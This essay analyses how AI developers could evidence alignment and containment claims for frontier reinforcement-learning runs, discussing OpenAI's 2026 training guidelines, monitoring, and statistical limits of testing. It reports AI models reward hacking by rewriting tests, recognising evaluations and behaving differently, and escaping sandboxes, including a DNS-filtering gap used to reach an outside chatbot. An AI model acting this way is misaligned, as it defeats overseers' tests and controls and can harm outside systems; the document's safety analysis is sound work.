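# Evidence for alignment and containment claims in frontier AI training

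## What the early guidelines ask a developer to show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The aviation and nuclear industries have long used safety cases, but AI developers took them up much later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the safety documentation that should come before the company trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model acts, receives a score and is adjusted to score higher.

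Such a document has to support two different kinds of claim. An alignment claim is about what a model will try to do, for example that it rarely takes harmful or unauthorised actions in given conditions. A containment claim is about what the model can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. There is little evidence for either kind of claim at present, and nobody has settled how much a developer should have before a training run begins.

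### How a training run can do harm

A large language model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. In a typical round of RL, the developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a program that fails its tests. The model reads files, writes code and runs commands until it stops. One complete attempt, from prompt to final action, is called a rollout. A grader, which may be a simple script or another model, scores the rollout. The developer then updates the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats for days or weeks, and the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. When the model is among the developer's most capable, this process is called a frontier RL run.

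In its simplest form the update from N rollouts is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,(R_i-\bar{R})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights, τᵢ for the i-th rollout, Rᵢ for its score, R̄ for the average score, and π_θ(τᵢ) for the probability that the model produces that rollout. A rollout that beats the average pulls the weights towards producing more like it. The thing to notice is that the rollout's merit enters the formula only through Rᵢ. If the model gets the failing tests to pass by rewriting the tests, and the grader checks only whether they pass, then Rᵢ is high and the cheating becomes more likely next time. This is reward hacking: getting a high training score without doing what the author of the task wanted.

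A model that only produced text for a grader could do little harm before its release. Frontier training runs now give the model tools and let it execute code, so its actions affect real machines during training, months before any customer sees the product. Developers therefore put the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what programs inside it can access, but sandboxes can fail. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledges that in July 2026 its models got around their isolation during internal evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data.

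OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. It required safeguards during development as well only for "Critical" capability, meaning one that could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that two developments had changed the situation: the Hugging Face incident, and preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused RL training for two weeks on models intended for deployment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it kept its largest planned frontier run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs and evaluations to "establish more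 evidence of alignment before proceeding".

In the same account, Help Net Security describes the company's approach as three safeguards that reinforce one another. Alignment makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely. Containment, in the form of security measures, limits what the model can access or affect. Monitoring detects concerning behaviour so that a person or an automated system can respond, but it protects people only if the response comes in time.

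### A safety case for one invented run

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers development. It states that a developer should be able to explain why its system is safe enough to develop or deploy, where "develop" includes training and "safe enough" means posing no unacceptable risk. OpenAI needs this broader version because a training run is development, not deployment.

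In a hypothetical example, a developer plans to train a model for three weeks on 50,000 software-repair tasks, with 40 attempts at each, for a total of two million rollouts. The model can run code in a sandbox and is not supposed to reach the internet. The top claim might be that training from this checkpoint, on these tasks, in this cluster, for three weeks, poses no unacceptable risk to anyone outside the developer's research systems. Three sub-claims support it, each with some evidence and at least one assumption that must hold for the evidence to support the sub-claim.

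| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: the model rarely tries to leave the sandbox or take other unauthorised actions | A pilot of 10,000 rollouts contained 3 such attempts | Later checkpoints behave like the model in the pilot |
| Containment: a model that tries to reach the internet fails | A red team, whose job is to try to defeat the safeguard, attacked the sandbox for two weeks with an existing checkpoint; once engineers had closed the holes it found, it got no further | The model does not become a much better attacker than that checkpoint |
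| Monitoring: if something does get through, staff stop the run before it causes damage | The monitor flagged 485 of 500 planted examples of misbehaviour; in a drill, staff stopped the run 12 minutes after an alert | Real misbehaviour resembles the planted examples, and damage takes longer than 12 minutes |

None of these sub-claims is enough to support the top claim on its own. At a rate of three attempts in 10,000 rollouts, two million rollouts would contain about 600 attempts. The sandbox has to withstand all of them, and a monitor that misses 3 cases in 100 would overlook about 18. A monitor is most likely to miss the kinds of behaviour that nobody thought to plant in the test, so those 18 would not be a random sample.

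The assumptions are the weakest part of the argument. If someone discovers a vulnerability in the sandbox software in the second week, the red team's result is still an accurate record of those two weeks, but it no longer supports the containment claim. A fact or doubt that breaks a step in this way is called a defeater, and a useful safety case lists the likely ones in advance.

Training also changes the system while the argument about it stays the same, a problem that mostly doesn't arise for a bridge or a finished aircraft. A run is meant to turn the first checkpoint into a more capable model, so evidence about that checkpoint supports only weaker conclusions about the last one, and these conclusions get weaker as the run gets longer. This is presumably one reason why OpenAI writes that a developer should need documentation before "continuing" a frontier run, and not just before starting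 one.

### The guidelines of 28 September

OpenAI calls what it has published "initial guidelines" and expects them to evolve. It is building towards safety cases, which it treats as an "aspirational north star", but doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. A framework to codify the practices is still in preparation. However, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, notes that OpenAI had already begun to put the recommendations into effect.

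The guidelines cover only RL training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They exclude both external deployment and internal deployment (when OpenAI's own staff use a model for their work). On a strict reading, they would also exclude the July incident, which happened during evaluations rather than a training run, although some of the individual guidelines apply more broadly.

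The technical safeguards begin with alignment, starting with the training data, where the aim is to avoid rewarding reward hacks. Developers should have AI agents and people review the datasets, repair faulty training environments, and adjust the graders so that a model loses score when it tries to exploit its environment. In the formula above, these steps change Rᵢ, with the aim of keeping the rewards for cheating rollouts below the average. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, outlines the post's headings and also lists an analysis of earlier runs here.

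For measurement, thezvi's outline lists offline alignment evaluations (tests on a checkpoint outside the training loop), backtesting, worst-case stress tests, and tracking of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains the worry that a model will recognise a test and adjust its behaviour to suit. If that happens often, a clean test result shows little about how the model behaves outside tests. The Indian Express adds that developers should set "blocking thresholds", levels of evaluation awareness at which work must stop.

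One alignment guideline exists mainly to support monitoring. Models of this type write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it. OpenAI wants to keep automated graders from reading it. Suppose a grader could read it and marked down every rollout in which the model wrote that it planned to cheat. The training update would make the model less likely to write such plans, but might not make it less likely to cheat. The developer could then have a model that is just as inclined to cheat and a transcript that reveals less about it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls the property at risk monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

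On containment, OpenAI recommends investing heavily in sandboxes and the research infrastructure that hosts them. Red teams should repeatedly attack the whole setup, including every service the model could touch during training, using checkpoints from frontier training runs (after a safety analysis of that use). The Indian Express quotes the example of an internet cache. This store of saved web pages is a seemingly harmless substitute for the internet, but the model can interact with the cache software, which may never have been built to withstand an attacker. Developers should also keep transcripts of what the agents did in storage that nobody can edit afterwards. According to 卜, this covers evaluations and internal deployment as well as training.

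The guidelines call for a live monitoring system with high recall, meaning that it flags a large share of real cases. Such a system can still raise many false alarms, which OpenAI evidently prefers to missed cases. 卜's account limits this requirement to *known* types of misaligned behaviour. Priority alerts go to a person on call, and the affected run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert within a set time.

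Under the operational guidelines, a member of another team writes a report arguing against the safety case, and several senior leaders review the case, each with a veto. The leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews reflect this. Internal overseers can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether its contents are valid. The developer also has a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a fresh security vulnerability, could invalidate the case. This plan is in effect a procedure for defeaters, and it is the operational guideline that most clearly treats the safety case as an argument that can stop being true.

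IT之家 also mentions that developers should be able to trace every downstream use of a model that turns out to be misaligned. Models now generate training data for other models and grade their rollouts, so a misaligned checkpoint can affect systems that never ran in the same sandbox.

The third part of the post covers what happens after an incident. OpenAI wants researchers to look for root causes in the training itself, using two methods. In an ablation, they remove one ingredient of the training, train again, and see whether the behaviour disappears. In a resampling experiment, they rerun the model many times from the same point to see whether the behaviour was a one-off or happens regularly. Staff receive regular updates during the investigation and, according to 卜, can apply to see the raw transcripts and samples from the misaligned model. OpenAI should quickly inform affected outsiders.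 It publishes the findings, the post-mortem and the operational changes once the investigation closes.

thezvi would count any attempt as an incident, even one that the safeguards blocked or that the model abandoned for strategic reasons, and does not find this definition in the guidelines. The objection seems right. If the model in the invented run makes 600 attempts to leave its sandbox and all of them fail, the result supports the containment claim but seriously weakens the alignment claim. An incident process that waits for harm would record none of those attempts.

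### Practices and results

The guidelines mix together three things that a reviewer would do well to keep apart: goals, practices and demands for evidence.

A goal names a result and leaves the method open, as in "monitor with high recall" or hardening the sandbox. A demand for evidence requires a finding about the model or the safeguard: how it scores on alignment evaluations, how it does under a worst-case stress test, how often it recognises a test and whether that rate stays under the blocking threshold, or what the ablation showed about the cause of an incident. A practice is something people must do, such as reviewing the datasets, hiding the reasoning from the graders, storing the transcripts where nobody can alter them, setting a time limit for alerts, writing the dissent, tying safety to performance reviews, or notifying third parties.

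The accounts by 卜, The Indian Express and thezvi together contain about twenty-five separate guidelines. About two-thirds prescribe a practice, though the exact figure depends on how one splits the guidelines, and a few could be classified either way. Perhaps a fifth demand evidence, and nearly all of those concern alignment or the investigation of incidents.

Following a practice does not prove that it achieved its aim. A developer can truthfully report that agents and people reviewed all 50,000 tasks in a dataset, but the alignment argument depends on how many exploitable tasks remain. The developer could plant a hundred faulty tasks and count how many the reviewers catch, or draw a random sample after the review and search it much harder. Either would provide evidence of how well the review worked. Similarly, "we attacked it for two weeks" describes the effort put into red-teaming, and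 the value of that effort depends on how good the attackers were and how well the defenders' repairs held up against a new attack. Keeping graders away from the chain of thought removes one known pressure on the model to conceal its reasoning, but whether the reasoning is informative needs a separate test.

OpenAI's own September incident shows that a developer can have a practice in place without getting the result it intended. On the 20th, an agent in training used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address lookup system, to query an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives the sequence. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff were unsure whether it should stop, and someone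 ended it manually two and a half hours later.

The rules that Help Net Security had reported in August required an alert within 30 minutes, and a pause if the teams could not establish within another 30 that it was a false alarm. In this case, the alert and the review came well within those limits, but the pause did not. The September guideline on unacknowledged alerts would probably not have helped either, because somebody did acknowledge this one. A reviewer who had asked only whether the company had a monitor, an on-call person and a deadline would have found all three.

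Asking for practices still has advantages. An auditor can verify that a practice took place but cannot verify a bare goal. When a field does not yet know how to measure the result it wants, asking developers to take sensible steps is the best instruction available. A developer that reviews its data, attacks its own sandboxes and keeps honest records is very likely running less risk than one that does not. The list of completed practices becomes a problem only when a developer offers it in place of a safety argument. thezvi thinks full adoption would put the field far ahead of where it is, but doubts that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. thezvi worries in particular about enumerating risks, which can cover only the failures somebody has thought of.

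### From research to release

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a model's output in any research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports an accompanying requirement that every research workload in which a model acts as an agent be linked to an approved safety case. "Workload" includes evaluations and data processing as well as RL experiments, so the requirement now covers the kind of work in which the July incident occurred.

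In late September a full safety case was an aspiration, and six weeks later every such job needed one. The documents may have improved a great deal in that time, but it seems at least as likely that the term now covers what OpenAI earlier called structured safety documentation. In that case, an outsider can infer from an "approved safety case" that a review took place, but not much about the strength of the argument.

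The post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes how OpenAI divides a model's development and use into three stages. In research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes. In internal deployment, its employees use them for practical work. In external deployment, they become available to people and organisations more broadly. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The September guidelines, which cover only RL training, belong to the research stage.

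The post also explains which safeguard OpenAI relies on most at each stage. During training, when alignment is least certain, it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. It now holds that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it isolates the work with restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and network boundaries that cut off the whole cluster, while teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out. It also concluded from the July incident that sandboxing alone is not enough. As access widens, alignment and system-level controls have to take over. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which covers the same post, reports that a model used inside the company may reach more of the internet, the staff's Slack messages, the code repositories and internal infrastructure. The main concerns at that point are models that get round security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive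 information to unauthorised destinations.

The order is sensible, and it makes a safety case easier to build at the research stage. A developer that can show strong containment may start a training run while knowing fairly little about what the model will try to do, and can use the run to find out. The difficulty comes at the first review. A model needs some of the access that the sandbox blocked in order to be useful to an employee, so the containment claim that supported the training run no longer describes the model's situation. The safety case then has to rely much more on the alignment claim, even though nearly all the evidence for that claim will have come from inside the sandbox.

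## How the strength of safety evidence is judged

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. An observation that is equally probable in both cases is not evidence, no matter how much work went into getting it. A completed list of practices is therefore weak evidence, because a developer whose dataset review caught almost nothing can submit the same list as one whose review caught everything.

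The same comparison applies to clean test results, failed red-team attacks and long periods of training without an incident. Any of these can be strong evidence or nearly worthless, and fairly simple arithmetic often shows which. All numbers below that describe an AI model, its safeguards or a training run are invented.

### What a clean test is worth

Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of an observation on a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let M be the claim that a model is misaligned, A the claim that it is aligned, and E the observation:

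$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(A\mid E)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(A)}\times\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid A)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which express what a reviewer believed before the observation. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the model is misaligned than if it is aligned. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, which express what the reviewer should believe afterwards.

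Suppose reviewers put the probability that a model is misaligned at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and the model then passes an alignment test. An aligned model would always pass, and a misaligned one would pass 90% of the time because the test seldom gives it a reason to misbehave. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so the odds fall to 0.225 and the probability of misalignment falls to about 18%. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, the odds would fall to 0.025 and the probability to about 2.4%. In both cases, a developer could report that the model passed its alignment evaluation.

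Reviewers will often disagree about the prior. A reviewer who started at 50% would end at 47% after the easy test and 9% after the hard one. But the two reviewers can still agree on the likelihood ratio, so a developer should try to establish that number. One way is to run the test on models deliberately trained to misbehave and count how many pass, although the count is useful only if real misalignment resembles the trained kind. If misaligned models can recognise the test, their pass rate moves towards 100% and the result becomes uninformative, which is why measured evaluation awareness matters so much for alignment claims.

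A failed test can be far more informative than a passed one. Suppose aligned models fail the easy test 1% of the time, perhaps because of a badly worded task, while misaligned models fail it 10% of the time. A misaligned model is ten times as likely to fail, so a failure raises the reviewers' probability of misalignment from 20% to about 71%. A developer can therefore reasonably respond strongly to a failure even if it mostly ignores passes on the same test.

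Repeating a weak test helps only if each repetition gives a misaligned model a new, independent chance of being caught. If 22 easy tests are independent in this sense and each has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, the combined ratio is 0.9 to the 22nd power, or roughly 0.1, which is as good as one hard test. If the model passes the first test because it recognises the developer's test-writing style, it will pass the other 21 for the same reason, and the combined ratio will stay near 0.9.

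### No failures in n trials

Much of the evidence about a model is a count of rollouts in which no failures occurred. Medicine has long had a rule for interpreting such counts. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. The rule, which they credit to the statistician Hanley, takes two lines to derive.

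If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record this long would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, called the rule of three, works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for n above 30.

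A developer that watches 3,000 rollouts and sees no attempt to leave the sandbox can therefore put an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of attempts. In a training run of ten million rollouts, that rate would mean 10,000 attempts. A pilot with no observed attempts thus does little to distinguish between a run with none and a run with 10,000. To bring the bound down to a single expected attempt, the developer would need 30 million rollouts without an attempt, three times as many as in the run itself.

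The calculation also works after a few failures, though the constant changes. The pilot in the earlier example had 3 attempts in 10,000 rollouts, a rate that would give about 600 in a run of two million. The 95% upper bound on that rate is nearly 8 in 10,000, so the sandbox might have to withstand about 1,550 attempts.

A 95% bound leaves out whatever the reviewer believed beforehand, so it is not a 95% probability that the true rate lies below it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation for this reason. For an observer who starts in a particular kind of complete ignorance, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing, and so an even chance of lasting as long again. After 3,000 clean rollouts, the formula gives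 a probability of about 0.03% that the next ten million will also be clean. A reviewer with good reasons to expect a safe model would get a much higher figure, but it would come mostly from those reasons and hardly at all from the 3,000 rollouts.

Statisticians have also warned against using the bound as a cautious default. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, an article on possible events that have not yet occurred in the data, argues that basing a later decision on an upper bound can backfire. Suppose a developer must choose between an old sandbox with 3,000 clean trials and a new one with 300. The bounds are 0.1% and 1%, so the old one looks ten times as safe, even if engineers have excellent reasons to think the new design is better. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds gives a result more conservative than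 the chosen 5% level. The bound still correctly describes what a clean record can rule out. But because of these problems, a developer should publish the counts as well, so that others can redo the calculation.

### Thirty environments, 3,000 rollouts

The rule of three needs independent trials, and rollouts usually aren't. Suppose the 3,000 clean rollouts came from 30 environments, with 100 attempts in each. A model that finds nothing worth exploiting in an environment on its first attempt will probably find nothing on the next 99. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry about the same information:

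$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of rollouts per environment, and ρ is the correlation between rollouts in the same environment, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 rollouts provide about as much evidence as 59 independent ones (3,000/50.5). The bound therefore rises from 0.1% to about 5%, which for the ten-million-rollout run is an increase from 10,000 attempts to about 500,000.

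The formula was built for averages, so it is only an approximation here, but a rough model of the problem gives the same answer. Suppose most environments have no flaw that the model would exploit, while a few have one that it exploits in about half its attempts. A hundred attempts per environment are more than enough to expose any flawed environment in the sample, so the developer has learned that all 30 were sound. Up to 10% of all environments could still be flawed, and because the model exploits those in about half its attempts, its overall exploit rate could be as high as 5%.

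More rollouts in the same environments would hardly help. If the correlation ρ between outcomes in the same environment is 0.5, 30 environments can never give an effective sample size above 60, however many rollouts each one gets. Running 3,000 different environments once each would give an effective sample size of 3,000, provided they were a fair sample of the environments in the run. When a developer reports a clean pilot, the number of distinct environments is often more informative than the number of rollouts.

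A record with no failures contains no information about whether failures cluster, so the developer has to estimate ρ from earlier runs in which failures did occur, or show how the bound changes over a plausible range of values. If ρ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the bound would be about 1.1%.

### Doubt about the argument

All of these calculations assume that the reasoning around them is sound. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that reasoning. Its opening example is a program that handles 4,602 demands without failing. By the same derivation as before, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, an assessor can be 99% confident that the program fails less than once in a thousand demands. But this holds only if the test cases are representative of real use and the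 checker detects every failure. An assessor who isn't sure of those assumptions should be less than 99% confident.

Let x be the probability that the claim is wrong, and p the highest failure probability that the claim allows if it is right. In the worst case, a system whose claim is wrong is certain to fail. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le x + (1-x)\,p$$

If a safety case concludes that a training run has a 0.01% probability of seriously harming outsiders, but reviewers think there is a 5% chance that some step in the argument is broken, the probability of harm could be as high as 5.01%, about 500 times the claimed figure. Improving the sandbox until the 0.01% fell to zero would still leave an upper bound of 5%. These bounds assume that a broken argument always means harm, which is severe, since many broken arguments have true conclusions. But even if harm followed only one time in ten, the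 total would be about 0.5%, some fifty times the claim.

Bishop and colleagues regard the bound as too conservative to be practical when it rests on prior belief alone. To treat a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 as certain, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true figure was below 1 in 10,000. A record of operation without failures quickly lowers the bound. In their example, an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than 0.05% of demands. Before any testing, the expert can safely assume only that the failure probability is below about 1.05%. After just 50 demands without a failure, this drops to 0.057%, because a very unreliable system would probably have failed by then. However long the clean record becomes, the figure never drops below the original 0.05% unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults at all. Someone might believe that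 about a very simple program with a formal proof, but it is hard to see how anyone could believe it about a large language model.

The calculation is conservative for one randomly chosen demand, and Bishop and colleagues warn against compounding its result to estimate the chance of no failures over many demands. A developer who wants a figure for ten million rollouts has to calculate the worst case for that number directly.

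The value of x depends mostly on how past claims turned out. In slides for a workshop on dependable computing, Strigini (2023) proposed studying past claims to learn how much to doubt new ones, according to the kind of system and the kind of claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in mature industries where a costly assessment before operation turned out to be badly wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that such errors are frequent and does not attribute them to wickedness. AI developers have hardly any record of safety cases for training runs against which to check a figure like 5%. An outsider who assumed that they argue as reliably as aircraft manufacturers would probably overestimate their reliability.

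### What testing could not show in 1993

In civil aviation, catastrophic failure conditions must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Two papers in 1993 showed, using slightly different arguments, that testing cannot establish such a low failure rate for complex software.

Littlewood and Strigini used the formula above to show that an observer who has no prior reason to trust the software, and wants an even chance that it will run for a billion hours without failing, must first watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. An observer can conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they essentially believed it before the test.

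In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would have to last. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. With ten copies of the system on test, the first failure would take around 114,000 years. With ten thousand copies, it would take 114 years, but they thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten at once.

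Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing gains in reliability. In test data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time to the next failure was about 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures, and 1/70 after 130. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much worse that fault could make the program. After any repair, the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long period without failures.

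A developer's track record is doubtful evidence of safety. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and one starts with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe training runs, the probability that the sixth is safe is therefore six in seven. The formula assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, which favors a company training its most capable model yet.

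Testing can still support claims of modest reliability. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, its software-based protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system, for which a stronger reliability claim could be justified. The regulators accepted the weaker claim for the software on qualitative evidence, and extensive statistical testing later supported it with high confidence.

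Whether AI training needs ultra-high reliability depends on what a single rollout can do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a whole period of deployment. If a developer applied that figure to a run of ten million rollouts, any one of which could cause the catastrophe, each rollout would have to be safe to about one part in ten billion, even though 0.1% looks lenient beside the aviation figure. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30 billion clean rollouts. If a sandbox stopped 999 of every 1,000 dangerous attempts, 30 million would be enough, provided the attempts most likely to get past the sandbox are not also the most harmful. Dependence of this kind between safeguards is a problem for containment claims.

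### Models that change while they are tested

Some premises behind the 1993 results no longer hold for AI models. A developer can run thousands of copies of a checkpoint at once, so calendar time limits testing much less than it did for aircraft computers. The ratio of testing to use still matters as much, because training also runs thousands of copies at once. A test of 30 million rollouts might take only weeks, but it would still use about three times as many rollouts as the training run it was supposed to justify.

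Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that are used rarely and can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could be shown to meet the aviation standard in 16 days, whereas one that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years. They set this case aside because real-time systems rarely receive inputs so far apart, but some of a developer's safeguards do fit it. Staff might use an emergency stop such as OpenAI's Control Room five times in a run, and could rehearse it 3,000 times beforehand on harmless jobs. If every rehearsal worked, the upper bound on the chance of failure would be 0.1% for each use and about 0.5% for all five. Direct testing can therefore support a strong claim about such a safeguard, as long as the rehearsals resemble the emergency.

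The assumption of a constant failure rate holds up less well, and testing is harder without it. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that if the rate varies with time, a tester has to estimate it separately at each point of interest. In a run with 20 checkpoints, the developer would have to run the 3,000 test rollouts at each one. Even then, each checkpoint would be tested only after the training rollouts that produced it, too late to prevent any harm from those rollouts.

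A training update resembles a software repair, except that it alters the whole model and happens thousands of times in a run. Engineers in other fields build trust in new designs by making each one only slightly different from the last. Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning only where the interactions between parts are simple and well understood, which is not true of a neural network. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) derives confidence bounds by combining statistical evidence with a claim of improvement. Using evidence about an old checkpoint to support a new one would require a similar claim, that the new one is at least as safe. Training does not guarantee this, and if some graders reward cheating, the later checkpoint may well be less safe.

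The remaining premises were already hard to satisfy in 1993. Tests had to be representative of use, and Clymer and colleagues describe two ways in which tests of AI systems may fall short. Conditions can differ between testing and use, for example when thousands of users try harder than the evaluators did to provoke bad behaviour. And some inputs that cause catastrophic misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use. A conventional program at least gives the same response to the same input in the laboratory and in flight, whereas an AI model may detect small differences between testing and use and change its behaviour.

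The bound also assumes that the monitor detects every failure. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so a monitor that misses half of the failures doubles the bound from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is tolerable. If the monitor never detects a particular kind of failure, d is zero for that kind, and the clean record puts no bound on how often it occurs.

Drawing on safety engineering, Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only one part of the case. They criticise safety arguments for AI that rest on a developer's failure to find problems before deployment. The statistics support this criticism, but they also limit what can replace testing. Design decisions are persuasive in aviation because engineers have a well-tested theory of why a wing holds. Nobody has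 a comparable theory of why a given training recipe produces a well-behaved model, so careful development justifies a somewhat better prior, but probably not an extremely good one.

### How medicine would grade the same evidence

Medicine uses a system called GRADE to deal with weaknesses in evidence that don't fit into a formula. An international working group of researchers and clinicians began developing it in 2000, and many bodies now use it to write treatment guidelines. GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence about a given outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons, usually by one or two levels each.

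AI has no agreed equivalent of GRADE. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen kinds of safety argument for practicality, maximum strength and scalability to very powerful systems, and none received the top rating on all three. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's hope that international standards will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Until then, GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating of evidence can be tried on the 3,000 clean rollouts from 30 environments.

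| Reason to mark down | In a medical study | In the clean pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Doctors who know which patients got the drug judge the results | The developer writes the tests, grades them and wants to start the run |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree for no clear reason | One pilot cannot show whether other test suites would agree |
| Indirectness | The patients, treatment or outcome differ from those of interest | An early checkpoint in test environments stands in for later checkpoints in training |
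| Imprecision | The range of plausible effects is wide | The rate could be anything from zero to about 5% |
| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome results stay in a drawer | Outsiders may never hear of pilots that went badly |

The pilot has no comparison group, so its evidence would start at a rating of low, and either indirectness or imprecision would be enough to lower it to very low. A very low rating would mean that the pilot gives little reason to be sure the model is safe, although the model may in fact be perfectly safe.

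An ablation would provide stronger evidence. If a developer randomly assigns several models to train with a suspect dataset and several to train without it, and finds the bad behaviour only in the first group, the result resembles a randomised trial and could start with a GRADE rating of high. GRADE also lets reviewers raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when a larger dose is associated with a larger effect. In AI training, the equivalent would be a series of earlier runs in which attempts to cheat fell steadily as the developer removed more of the exploitable tasks.

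GRADE fits worst in its handling of indirectness. Lowering the rating by a level or two makes sense when researchers tested a drug on slightly younger patients than those who will take it, because the effect in older patients is likely to be similar, though perhaps smaller. But a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test might behave badly when it sees no sign of one. Drug trials guard against a similar problem by blinding, which keeps patients from knowing whether they have received the drug or a placebo. If the model can tell that it is being tested, the blinding has failed, and its good behaviour may deserve no weight as evidence.

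## Evidence that a model is contained

Failed blinding weakens evidence about alignment more than evidence about containment. An unplugged cable carries no data whether or not the model has recognised the test, so a developer can learn a lot about containment without knowing anything about the model's motives. But a containment claim is hard to establish because it has to hold against everything the model could do, including things nobody has yet seen it do.

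### Stating the claim

"The model runs in a sandbox" is too vague to test. For the invented three-week run, a testable claim might be that there is at most a 1% chance that any copy of the model will open a connection to a machine outside the cluster from 1 to 21 March. The claim would apply only if the cluster stays as engineers recorded it on 28 February, no more than 2,000 copies run, and the model is no better at attacking software than checkpoint 12.

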